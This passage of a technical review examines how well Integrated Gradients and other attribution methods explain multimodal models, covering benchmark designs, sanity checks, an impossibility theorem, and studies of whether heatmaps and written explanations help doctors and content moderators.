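*Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker et al.) chooses the order and size of patch scores to optimize these metrics directly, and beats seven other methods by an average of 12% across 12 metrics. A high score on the same kind of test therefore partly reflects that optimization. VTRACE is similarly both calibrated and tested with masking.

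### Planted evidence

Another approach is to build tasks where we know in advance which modalities are needed. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired pictures of colored digits with text records containing an independently chosen number. They trained one classifier to predict the digit, which requires only the image, another to predict the number in the text, which requires only the text, and a third to predict both.

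They used these classifiers to test their own method, which searches for edits to the image and text that change the prediction. The method then uses the edited inputs as the baseline and separates image, text and interaction effects with four runs, as described earlier. For the two classifiers that needed only one modality, the method correctly identified that modality for every input tested.

Hasić and colleagues also added shortcuts to the data. In the digit dataset, a 3 × 3 pixel marker in the corner revealed the class of 2% of the pictures. In the chest X-ray dataset, a hospital marker on 6% of the images indicated an abnormal result. They flagged predictions whose balance between modalities was unusual for the model. This separated shortcut cases from the rest almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on the X-rays.

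The single-modality test is worth running even though, in theory, the dummy axiom guarantees that IG passes it. A classifier that has learned not to use the text in normal examples may still respond to half-faded text along the integration path.

The test is still easy because the correct shares are close to 0% and 100%. A method could pass this test and still give 70% to a modality that contributes 40%. A harder version would use a model whose target score is a known weighted sum of evidence from the picture and the caption, with different weights in each trial.

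For existing language models, researchers have to choose the questions instead of training the model. *MoGround* (2026) has a model answer each candidate question with the image alone, the caption alone and both, and drops questions whose answers don't point to a single modality. This establishes which modality contains the information, but another model might still answer from the other one, for instance by guessing from the caption. A faithful attribution should then reflect the guess.

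### Conflicting evidence

Conflict tests show which source the model followed. In *VTK-Bench* (2026), the answer options correspond to the image, the accompanying text or the model's prior knowledge, so the chosen option indicates the source.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a wolf howling at the sun. Given only the words "The wolf is howling at the", LLaVA-NeXT assigned "moon" a probability of 78%. When the picture was added, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" became the most likely continuation at 26%. In Gemma 3, "moon" fell from 100% to 0.02%, and "sun" reached 44%.

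If the target score is the log-probability of "sun" minus that of "moon", a faithful attribution should give the picture a positive total. Ortu and colleagues instead tested whether the scores located the object in the picture that caused the conflict. They outlined the object and compared the average score inside the outline with the average outside. Attention from a selected group of attention heads located the object better than plain gradients did, but Ortu and colleagues did not test IG.

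*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) gives a model a picture and a caption that disagree and instructs it to report what one of them shows. This design could also test the balance of attribution between image and text. An analyst could keep the picture and caption the same and change only the instruction. When the model's answer switches from the caption's version to the picture's, the attribution for that answer should move to the picture.

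### A test on chest X-rays

Integrated Jacobians did well at matching human drawings of the relevant objects in COCO pictures, but a match doesn't prove that the model used those objects. Shen points out that such tests can also penalize a method that correctly follows a model's hallucination. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by first checking that the marked region affected the answer.

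They started with three collections of X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around findings. Six open models answered the question "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" for each one. A case stayed in the test for a given model only if it passed three steps:

1. The model answered correctly.
2. Its answer changed when an image-editing model removed the finding from inside the box.
3. Its answer stayed the same after similar edits outside the box.

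This left 1,880 cases with direct answers and 2,060 in which the model reasoned first. Most correct answers failed the second or third step. On the ImaGenome collection, Gemma 3 4B answered 84.7% of the questions correctly, but only 3.0% of the questions passed all three steps. The medical model MedGemma 4B answered 57.9% correctly, and 19.9% passed. All the questions were about findings that experts had marked, so a model could do well by tending to answer yes.

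Xiong and colleagues compared 11 existing methods: three based on attention, four on gradients (including IG), two on asking the model to point out its evidence and two on masking parts of the picture. They turned each map into boxes and measured the overlap with the experts' boxes (intersection divided by union, in %). The table shows some of the results for direct answers, along with those of MedFocus, the method they propose.

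| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| GradCAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

IG did badly, but not as badly as its overlap scores suggest. Gradient-weighted attention covered nearly all of the experts' boxes by highlighting very large areas, which gave it the best result of any existing method on two of the three collections. For IG, by contrast, the standard procedure kept only the top 10% of nonzero pixels, and the resulting boxes covered about a fifth of the area the experts had marked.

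When Xiong and colleagues tuned the cutoff for each model, IG's average overlap doubled from 13.2% to 26.4%. The other two methods they tuned scored slightly lower, with occlusion at 25.8% and a single attention head at 25.3%. MedFocus reached 37.9% without a cutoff.

Precision is the proportion of the highlighted area that lies inside the experts' boxes. With the standard cutoff, IG's precision was 46%, 15% and 34% on the three collections. The results for gradient-weighted attention imply that randomly placed highlights would reach at most about 39%, 8% and 23%. IG therefore found some of the evidence, but a doctor couldn't rely on it to locate a finding.

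MedFocus divides the X-ray into anatomical regions such as the left lung, blacks out one region or a pair at a time, and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. Its regions come from ImaGenome, which may partly explain why its lead was largest on that dataset. On VinDR-CXR, it was barely ahead of occlusion, which blacks out small squares.

The study tests only whether a method finds the right location within the picture. The wording of the question hardly varied, and a method could get every box right while assigning far too much or too little to the image as a whole. The boxes also mark the evidence needed to answer the question, which may not be all the evidence the model used.

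### Randomizing the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the more basic requirement that an attribution should change when the model does. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively, layer by layer, or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. In a second check, they trained a network on shuffled labels. If the map hardly changes in either check, it can't explain what the model learned.

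Guided backpropagation, which scored best on MAS in the warplane example, failed the first check. IG has generally done better. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the rank correlation between the original and new IG maps fell to nearly zero once the last layer of an image classifier was randomized. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) repeated the check on a vision transformer for medical images, and IG's maps changed the most of the methods compared. The cosine similarity between its maps before and after randomization was 0.628, while it stayed close to 1 for two methods with strong deletion and insertion results.

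Whether a method passes can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that passing isn't enough to establish faithfulness, because a method can be sensitive to the weights and still be useless for a particular purpose.

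Published randomization checks on multimodal language models are hard to find. *RiVaT-Fuse* (2026) tests completeness, deletion and insertion on a smaller multimodal predictor, but states that it did not include randomization checks.

The check could easily be extended to modality shares. If the image gets 76% of the absolute attribution in a trained model and about the same in a copy with random weights, the share probably reflects the number and norms of the image tokens more than anything the model learned. Randomizing only the projector would test the image side separately, because the language model would then receive image tokens it was never trained to use.

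### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that IG can be no better than guessing at some questions about how the output responds to small changes in one feature from its actual value. Two examples are whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases, and whether it changes at all.

The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including IG and standard Shapley-based methods. It makes two assumptions:

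- The feature can vary continuously over an interval wider than the range in question, and the baseline has some probability of lying in that interval but outside the range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For each of the two behaviors that the user wants to tell apart, it includes every model that follows this behavior inside the range and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks can satisfy this.

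Take any rule that decides between the two behaviors using only the attribution. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models with the first behavior, that the rule recognizes it, and let sensitivity be the same for the second behavior. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

A coin flip gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no such rule can guarantee a better result.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One model is $f(x) = x$, and another rises as $3x$ until $x = 0.5$, then falls as $2 - x$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness Integrated Gradients must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But increasing $x$ slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

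The proof also covers groups of features, so it applies to modality totals. A positive total for the tumbleweed picture doesn't guarantee that a slightly more prominent tumbleweed would make the model more likely to flag the post.

The theorem concerns worst-case models, which training may rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested both questions on them, moving each feature by up to 10% of its range. IG and SHAP, a Shapley-based method, performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The image features were single pixels, whose separate effects are usually tiny, so token or modality scores might do better. IG's poor results on the tables are harder to explain this way, since most tables had only about ten features.

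Changing the attribution method may not be enough to make an explanation informative. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be computing. They prove that even gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and they derive conditions under which explanations become informative.

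### Asking a narrower question

The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution scores, but the user can also run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for detecting whether a feature matters near its current value. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, and we want to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range of $\delta$. With $n$ randomly chosen values of the feature, there is a test that never raises a false alarm and detects the effect with a probability of at least

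$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten features, so the same guarantee is impractical for 576 image tokens.

Questions about whole modalities take much less compute to answer. IG can also answer some of them, because they fall outside the theorem. For example, with the caption held fixed, the picture's total attribution is the difference between the model's outputs in two runs, as we saw with conditional baselines.

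A realistic edit can replace the blank baseline, as in the X-ray study. For the tumbleweed post, the analyst could swap in a photograph of a crowd and check whether the model still flags the caption, then restore the tumbleweed and change "love" to "hate". If the flag disappears both times, the model's decision depended on the combination of image and caption, however IG divides the attribution between them.

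## What the attributions do for human reviewers

A faithful attribution can still be useless to the person who reads it. Reviewers have several tasks, and each calls for a different output.

| Task | Most suitable output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's answers to new inputs | Modality shares and interactions for many inputs | They show whether the model usually ignores one modality |
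| Catch a wrong answer | Words linked to image regions, or a playable audio clip | The reviewer can check whether "dog" is linked to a dog |
| Find a spurious cue | Heatmaps and word scores for many inputs | A marker or word that keeps scoring highly stands out |
| Justify a decision to the person affected | The effect of removing each modality | It is easy to put into words |

These pairings follow from what each output contains. Experiments with people have often found less benefit than we would expect from them.

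### Predicting the model's answers

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) recruited 280 online workers to predict the behavior of a model that answered questions about photographs. Each worker saw one question with 100 different photographs. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

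Workers who saw the model's actual results on the first 50 photographs predicted its exact answer 51.11% of the time on the next 50, compared with 21.27% for workers without feedback. With feedback, accuracy at predicting whether the answer would be correct also rose, from 62.66% to about 76%.

Explanations made no significant difference, with or without feedback. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried maps of the model's attention to the image and the question, bar charts of its confidence, and heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at a late layer of an image network. The heatmaps probably contained useful information. A small network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted the model's failures with 73.14% accuracy, compared with 65% for one given ordinary image features instead of the map. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent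 patterns in the explanations.

Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had more encouraging results from a much smaller study in *MultiViz*. They asked people to predict the outputs of several multimodal models, with three people in each condition and 20 examples per model. Each row of the table adds one kind of information to the rows above it.

| Information shown | Questions about pictures (%) | Movie genres (%) |
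|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for each modality | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| Cross-modal interactions | 65.0 | 53.7 |
| Input parts that activate the model's main internal features | 61.7 | 56.7 |
| Other examples that activate the same features | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Weight of each feature in the prediction | 81.7 | 65.0 |

Interactions appear to help, but three people per condition is too few to be confident. The study also had no condition without explanations, so it can't show whether the separate scores were better than no explanation. And because people saw the explanations while they were predicting, some explanations may have revealed the answer without helping them understand how the model works.

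### Finding a spurious cue

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) avoided that problem by hiding the explanations during the test. Each of the 1,150 online participants saw heatmaps from only one method, or none. In each of three rounds, they studied five images with the model's predictions and any heatmaps, then predicted the model's output on seven new images without heatmaps.

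The first model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second classified leaves from two plant families that a layperson can't easily tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows how often participants predicted the model's output in the third test (in %).

| Task | No heatmap | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
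|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9 | 73.2 | 78.0 | 84.1 |
| Leaves | 78.6 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 82.4 |
| Foxes | 58.8 | 58.3 | 61.4 | 54.1 |

Over all three tests, IG helped significantly with the leaves but not with the biased husky model, where Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion did. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Scores on the deletion test didn't predict which methods would be useful, and the more faithful methods were, if anything, slightly less useful.

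Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail when people need to know what the model detected, not just where. The maps for the two foxes highlighted regions that looked very similar. A heatmap for the tumbleweed post could likewise highlight the street without showing that its emptiness mattered.

Attributions have also helped experts find specific faults. In one of Halbe's examples, a model changed its answer from "yellow" to "1" after he added a phrase to the question, and he used IG scores to trace the change to the word "many". Liang and colleagues used their tool to examine the errors of LXMERT, the older question-answering model, and found it was right on only 5.5% of questions where blue was either the correct answer or the model's answer. The cause was a bug in a popular code library that swapped the red and blue channels of the images. They needed example images and the source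 code as well as attributions to find it.

### Catching a wrong answer

Heatmaps have been less successful at exposing individual errors. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 online studies with 950 participants. In one, people saw a photograph of a bird with a Grad-CAM heatmap for the model's prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. The study had no group without heatmaps, so we can't tell how much of this trust came from them.

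In another study, participants saw the heatmaps for four possible species side by side and had to choose the right species. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Even so, participants across the studies liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the stakes.

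Studies with doctors can separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not significant. The study was one of only eight (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

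Two studies of melanoma diagnosis used explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the model's predictions raised doctors' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy significantly further, but doctors became more trusting and confident. In the later *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, a small but significant gain. Of these dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

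A reviewer can also wrongly reject an answer because its heatmap looks odd. Shen describes a model that correctly answered a question about a sports picture using the surface and lines of the court, while people looked at the players.

### Heatmaps and written explanations

Multimodal language models can explain their answers in words, which reviewers may find easier to follow than a heatmap. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps in a study of 85 doctors and medical students, who each judged 80 chest X-rays. A model gave them advice that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation or with both.

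Written explanations made participants rely too much on the advice. Adding a heatmap reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful explanation. Three radiologists rated the medical accuracy of each explanation. When the advice was wrong, explanations rated as accurate misled participants into accepting it. In one case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and a highly rated explanation persuaded participants to agree.

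The same thing could happen in moderation. A heatmap could correctly highlight a tumbleweed and thereby make a mistaken flag more convincing.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations from GPT-4, which received both the patient's description and the scans. The study randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases. The last column of the table shows how often the radiologists followed the model when both its diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

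| Support | Accuracy compared with no AI (percentage points) | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 (not significant) | 30.6% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | +2.5 (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 | 30.4% |

Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with this format and 75% with the plain diagnosis. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues controlled for whether the advice was right, but they found no significant benefit in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The result is also not evidence that the reasoning was faithful, because a written argument can help a doctor check a diagnosis even if the model's output depended on something else.

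Other ways of presenting explanations look promising. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) reports that showing people quality scores for a model's written explanations can reduce overreliance. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), participants used heatmaps on documents to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Documents may suit heatmaps unusually well because the highlighted text can contain the answer. Participants also said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong, though they might not do so in practice.

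### Brain scans with four modalities

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, studied whether heatmaps assign importance to the right modality and whether doctors can use them. They trained a network to distinguish lower-grade from high-grade brain tumors using four types of MRI scan (T1, T1C, T2 and FLAIR), and it reached 87.8% accuracy. These four modalities are all images, so they differ less than a picture and a caption do.

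Doctors care which scan a heatmap highlights. One neurosurgeon reported spending 90% of the time on T1C, which shows the tumor after an injection of contrast agent. In another comment, a doctor rated a heatmap 75 out of 100 because it marked the tumor well on FLAIR but should have given priority to T1C.

Jin and colleagues compared 16 heatmap methods. To find the true importance of each modality, they computed its Shapley value, using the network's accuracy with the other scans present or set to zero. They then added up the positive heatmap values for each modality and checked whether these sums ranked the modalities in the same order as the Shapley values. A correlation of 1 means the order was the same.

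Their second measure, modality-specific feature importance (MSFI), also considers location. Let $\varphi_m$ be the importance of modality $m$, and let $q_m$ be the fraction of that modality's heatmap that lies inside the tumor. Then

$$\mathrm{MSFI} = \frac{\sum_m \varphi_m\, q_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}.$$

Suppose T1C has an importance of 0.8 and FLAIR 0.2, and the tumor contains 60% of the T1C heatmap and 30% of the FLAIR heatmap. The MSFI is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. Multiplying every FLAIR score by 10 doesn't change these fractions, so the MSFI is still 0.54. The MSFI gives more weight to good localization in the important modalities, but it can't detect a wrong balance between modalities. The correlation detects a wrong balance only if it changes the order of the modalities.

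The researchers also made synthetic scans in which the tumor's shape on T1C always matched the correct label, while the shape on FLAIR matched it only 70% of the time. Tests showed that the network trained on these scans relied on T1C alone, so the correct attribution was known. The table shows seven of the methods, with doctors' ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Correlation with true order | MSFI, real scans | MSFI, synthetic scans | Doctors' rating |
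|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| Grad-CAM | none | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0 |

Grad-CAM has no correlation score because it produces one map for all four scans. IG usually ranked the modalities roughly correctly, though results varied a lot between patients. IG was much worse at locating the evidence, with only 22% of its T1C heatmap inside the tumor on the synthetic scans. Jin and colleagues discarded negative values, so the study doesn't test IG's signed totals.

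Six neurosurgeons rated how well the heatmaps matched their clinical judgment. They hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). They rated SmoothGrad highest, although it was one of the worst methods on the synthetic scans, and gave a rating of 0.1 to gradient × input, which was the best at ordering the modalities. These ratings are rough because they cover only one correct and one incorrect prediction.

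The neurosurgeons tended to assume that a heatmap faithfully showed how the model reached its decision, and they accepted or rejected the prediction according to whether the map looked plausible. This would often fail, because a doctor couldn't tell from a single map whether the prediction was correct. For 12 of the 16 methods, including IG, MSFI differed significantly between correct and wrong predictions, but the two groups overlapped too much to separate individual cases.

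Five of the six said they would look at heatmaps when they doubted the prediction or wanted to verify it. None chose meeting legal or ethical requirements as a reason.

### Moderators and listeners

Studies of content moderation have mostly tested written explanations. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), structured explanations helped 25 Snapchat moderators judge posts from a public dataset faster. Faster review helps with a long queue, but moderators can still accept wrong flags.

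For memes, the evidence is mainly evaluators' ratings. Evaluators in *Demystifying Hateful Content* (2025) read a model's interpretations of 150 hateful memes and gave most of them more than 3 out of 5 for qualities such as clarity and helpfulness. The study didn't measure whether the interpretations led to better decisions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that vision-language models sometimes classify a meme correctly but give flawed reasons, and that they can be too sensitive to particular keywords. A moderator who reads only the written justification could miss this oversensitivity, but attribution scores for each word might reveal it.

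Audio studies have similar limits. In *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024), 15 people rated how well an extracted clip matched the sound the model had predicted. In *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026), 20 annotators rated 600 written explanations of fake recordings, and the explanations guided by attributions matched the audio better. The annotators knew that every recording was fake, so the study can't show whether explanations help people detect deepfakes.

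*XSQ-AST* (2026) compared heatmaps with the moments when 40 listeners heard faults in synthetic speech. In 60% to 73% of samples, depending on the method, the heatmap peaked in the half of the recording that listeners had marked most. A randomly chosen moment would fall in that half about 50% of the time.

### What to show for a flagged post

The evidence suggests that a moderator should see more than a heatmap. Suppose a model flags the tumbleweed post, and the target score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The score is 2.5 for the full post, −0.2 without the picture, −0.4 without the caption and −0.5 without either, which is the baseline. The full post therefore scores 3.0 above the baseline. The picture alone adds 0.1 and the caption alone adds 0.3, so the remaining 2.6 comes from their interaction.

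| Figure | Value | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Black picture, padding for the caption, same instruction | The scores compare this post with a typical post |
| Signed IG totals | Picture +1.09, caption +1.88 | The modality with the brighter heatmap contributed more |
| Completeness error | 1% | The totals are accurate however few steps IG used |
| Score without the picture | −0.2 (45% "yes") | The caption is enough for a flag |
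| Score without the caption | −0.4 (40% "yes") | The picture is enough for a flag |
| Interaction | 2.6 of 3.0 | The caption is responsible for 63% of the problem |

The main result is that the model flags the picture and caption together, but neither one alone. This should come first because a moderator can understand it without knowing anything about IG. It is also the best basis for explaining the decision to the person who posted the meme. Saying that the caption was 63% responsible would suggest that the caption was mostly abusive by itself.

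Heatmaps can then show interested moderators which words and regions mattered, using a common or clearly labeled color scale. Interaction scores would suit this post better than ordinary IG scores because most of the increase comes from interaction.

The moderator still has to decide whether the combination breaks the platform's rules, because none of these figures measures whether the flag is right. Explanations can persuade people to accept a wrong answer, so it may be safer for moderators to record their own judgment before they see the attribution.

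### A reporting checklist

An auditor needs more detail than a moderator. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes ten items that every study using additive attributions should report. For the tumbleweed post, the report could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Model version; log-probability of "yes" minus "no" |
| 2. Features and display | Image and caption tokens; signed sums; common color scale |
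| 3. Baseline | Black picture and padding tokens |
| 4. Meaning of absence | Baseline values replace the missing tokens |
| 5. Path | Straight line between embeddings, 200 steps |
| 6. Axioms | Completeness holds; equal treatment of separate modalities isn't guaranteed |
| 7. Approximation | Completeness error; totals with twice as many steps |
| 8. Sanity check | Change in the scores after randomizing the model's weights |
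| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Joint deletion and insertion; effect of small input changes |
| 10. Known failures | Unequal embedding norms; arbitrary split of interactions |

The checklist is a proposal, not an established standard, and it covers additive methods in general. It has no separate items for interactions or for the effect of removing a whole modality, so a multimodal report should add both.

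The paper also warns against reading attributions as causal effects. A high score for a symptom, for example, means that the symptom contributed strongly to the model's output, not that it causes the disease.

### Who can run IG

IG needs gradients, so the analyst must have the model's weights or rely on someone who does. Reviewers outside the developer can therefore run it themselves only on open-weight models. The radiologists who used GPT-4, for example, couldn't have checked its answers with IG, and running IG on an open model would have explained only that model's answers.

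Even with access to the model's weights, a reviewer needs enough hardware to run many forward and backward passes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the compute required for Integrated Gradients as prohibitive for models with a trillion parameters.

Outside reviewers can still measure whole-modality effects on a closed model if the service returns log-probabilities. If it returns only text but samples its answers at random, they can estimate the probabilities by repeating each request. Suppose a reviewer sends each of the four versions of the tumbleweed post 100 times, with an empty caption in place of padding, and gets "yes" 92, 45, 40 and 38 times. The estimated interaction is about 2.6, with a standard error of about 0.5. This is enough to show that the flag depends mainly on the combination, but not which parts of the picture matter.
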